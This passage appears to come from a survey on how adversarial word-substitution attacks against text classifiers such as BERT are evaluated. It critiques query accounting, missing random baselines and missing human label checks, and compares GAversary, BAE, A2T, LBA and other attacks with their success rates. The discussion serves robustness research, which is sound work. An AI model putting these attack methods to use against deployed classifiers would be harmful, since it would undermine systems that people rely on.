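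Limiting the number of changed words can't replace having people check whether a text keeps its original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of changed words made no measurable difference to whether the label still applied, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious. People should label altered texts from every attack, mixed with unaltered originals to measure how often they mislabel unaltered text.

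A learned attacker's query count has to include the queries it used in training. RL-ATTACK, from Chen and colleagues, draws one altered text for every source text in a training batch, and the victim scores each one. With a batch of 32, for example, 10,000 updates would take at least 320,000 queries. On SNLI, training reduced the attack from 18 queries per text to 13, so the trained attacker would have to attack at least 64,000 texts to save as many queries as this training used. Training also made the attack stronger, which this calculation leaves out.

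Comparing a learned attacker with a random version shows whether it has learned anything useful. Explain2Attack saves queries by not ranking the words on the victim, but taking the words in random order does too. In the strict tests by Berger and colleagues, a random order had almost the same success rate as ranking by deletion and used 12.5 queries instead of 30. A learned ranking therefore has to beat both the random order and TextFooler. Yoo and colleagues found that order mattered much more with HowNet's larger candidate sets, where a random order lowered the success rate on Yelp from 91.9% to 72.3%.

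The equivalent test for a generator is to run it untrained. Fursov and colleagues did this with DILMA and found that random samples from the language model accounted for much of the effect. For a network like Gumbel Attack's perturber, a short fixed list of trigger words would be a suitable baseline.

For a fair comparison, the test texts must be new to the attacker, because a network can memorise what worked on its training texts. Hossam and colleagues trained some of their selectors on texts from the target's own test set, which is fair only if they excluded those texts from the evaluation. To show that an attacker works against classifiers in general, researchers must also test it on classifiers that played no part in its training, including retrained copies of the original target.

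### How recent evaluations compare

GAversary, a genetic algorithm attack from June 2026, meets few of these conditions. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady present it in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. To make a new change, the attack picks a word at random and estimates an embedding for its position from up to four words on each side. It then tries the real words closest to that embedding and keeps the one most damaging to the victim model's prediction.

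They compared GAversary with BAE and A2T. Each cell gives after-attack accuracy, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

| Victim and dataset | Original accuracy | GAversary | BAE | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 76.8% | 5.8% / 21.4% / 92 | 27.6% / 12.9% / 59 | 44.3% / 13.7% / 16 |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 19.5% / 20.7% / 133 | 36.5% / 13.7% / 63 | 59.8% / 12.0% / 18 |
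| BERT, AG's News | 95.1% | 73.2% / 12.3% / 218 | 81.6% / 7.3% / 123 | 82.9% / 7.7% / 27 |

GAversary was the strongest attack on every victim model, but unlike BAE and A2T, it had no rules on part of speech or similarity, and it changed far more words. The comparison had no random baseline or human check, and A2T's query count leaves out its gradient computations.

The results of Berger and colleagues suggest that the missing rules explain much of GAversary's lead. GAversary's success rate against BERT on MR works out at 76.8%. Without rules, their ranking by deletion succeeded on 99.8% of MR reviews, using slightly more queries but changing fewer words. Repeated random substitution reached 98.7% with 16 queries, though it changed more words. The candidate sets were not identical, so the comparison is only approximate.

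A human check could reverse the order of GAversary and BAE. If 55.4% of BAE's successes on MR kept their label, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, its valid success rate against BERT would be about 31%. GAversary would fall below that if fewer than 41% of its successes were valid. Singh and colleagues give examples of its substitutions. Changing "final" to "ultimate" is harmless, but changing "Congress" to "Senate" alters a fact, though not the topic of the news item.

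The reported running times and query counts rank GAversary and BAE differently. Against the CNN, GAversary made more queries but took 66 seconds, while BAE took 666. BAE was probably slower because it runs BERT to propose substitutes.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* meets the condition on candidates, since every method draws its replacement words from WordNet in the same way and attacks the same 1,000 texts. Its main tests don't limit how many words an attack may change, and its main results don't include a baseline that attacks words in random order. One of its methods, Dynamic Select, learns from separate validation texts how finely to split a text of a given length. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, Dynamic Select needed 456 queries, 31 more than ordinary greedy ranking, not counting the queries used on the validation texts.

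*PivotAttack* tested every attack at the same six query budgets, from 50 to 500. Its own attack's lead over other hard-label attacks grew with the budget, so a comparison at 50 queries alone would have understated the difference.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also count the queries an attack uses to find its starting point. LBA and four rival hard-label attacks begin with the same procedure, which replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then try to reduce the damage to the text. All five therefore have the same success rate, which is in effect a random baseline.

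With 50 queries per text, the random start succeeded against BERT on 90.66% of MR reviews. TextFooler succeeded on only 13.69%, despite having access to confidence scores, partly because it used many of its queries to rank the words. With 150 queries, the random start succeeded on 94.61% and TextFooler on 73.24%. But TextFooler also filters its substitutes for similarity of meaning, so the difference isn't due to the search alone.

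The later stages of LBA do improve the quality of the text. With 50 queries, LBA changed 14.0% of words, while the other hard-label attacks changed between 21.6% and 31.0%. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each attack, made with a budget of 100 queries. They chose the correct sentiment for 70.4% of LBA's MR reviews and for 62.8% to 67.5% of the others'. LBA's success rate at that budget was 93.57%, which corresponds to about 66% of reviews both fooling BERT and keeping their label.
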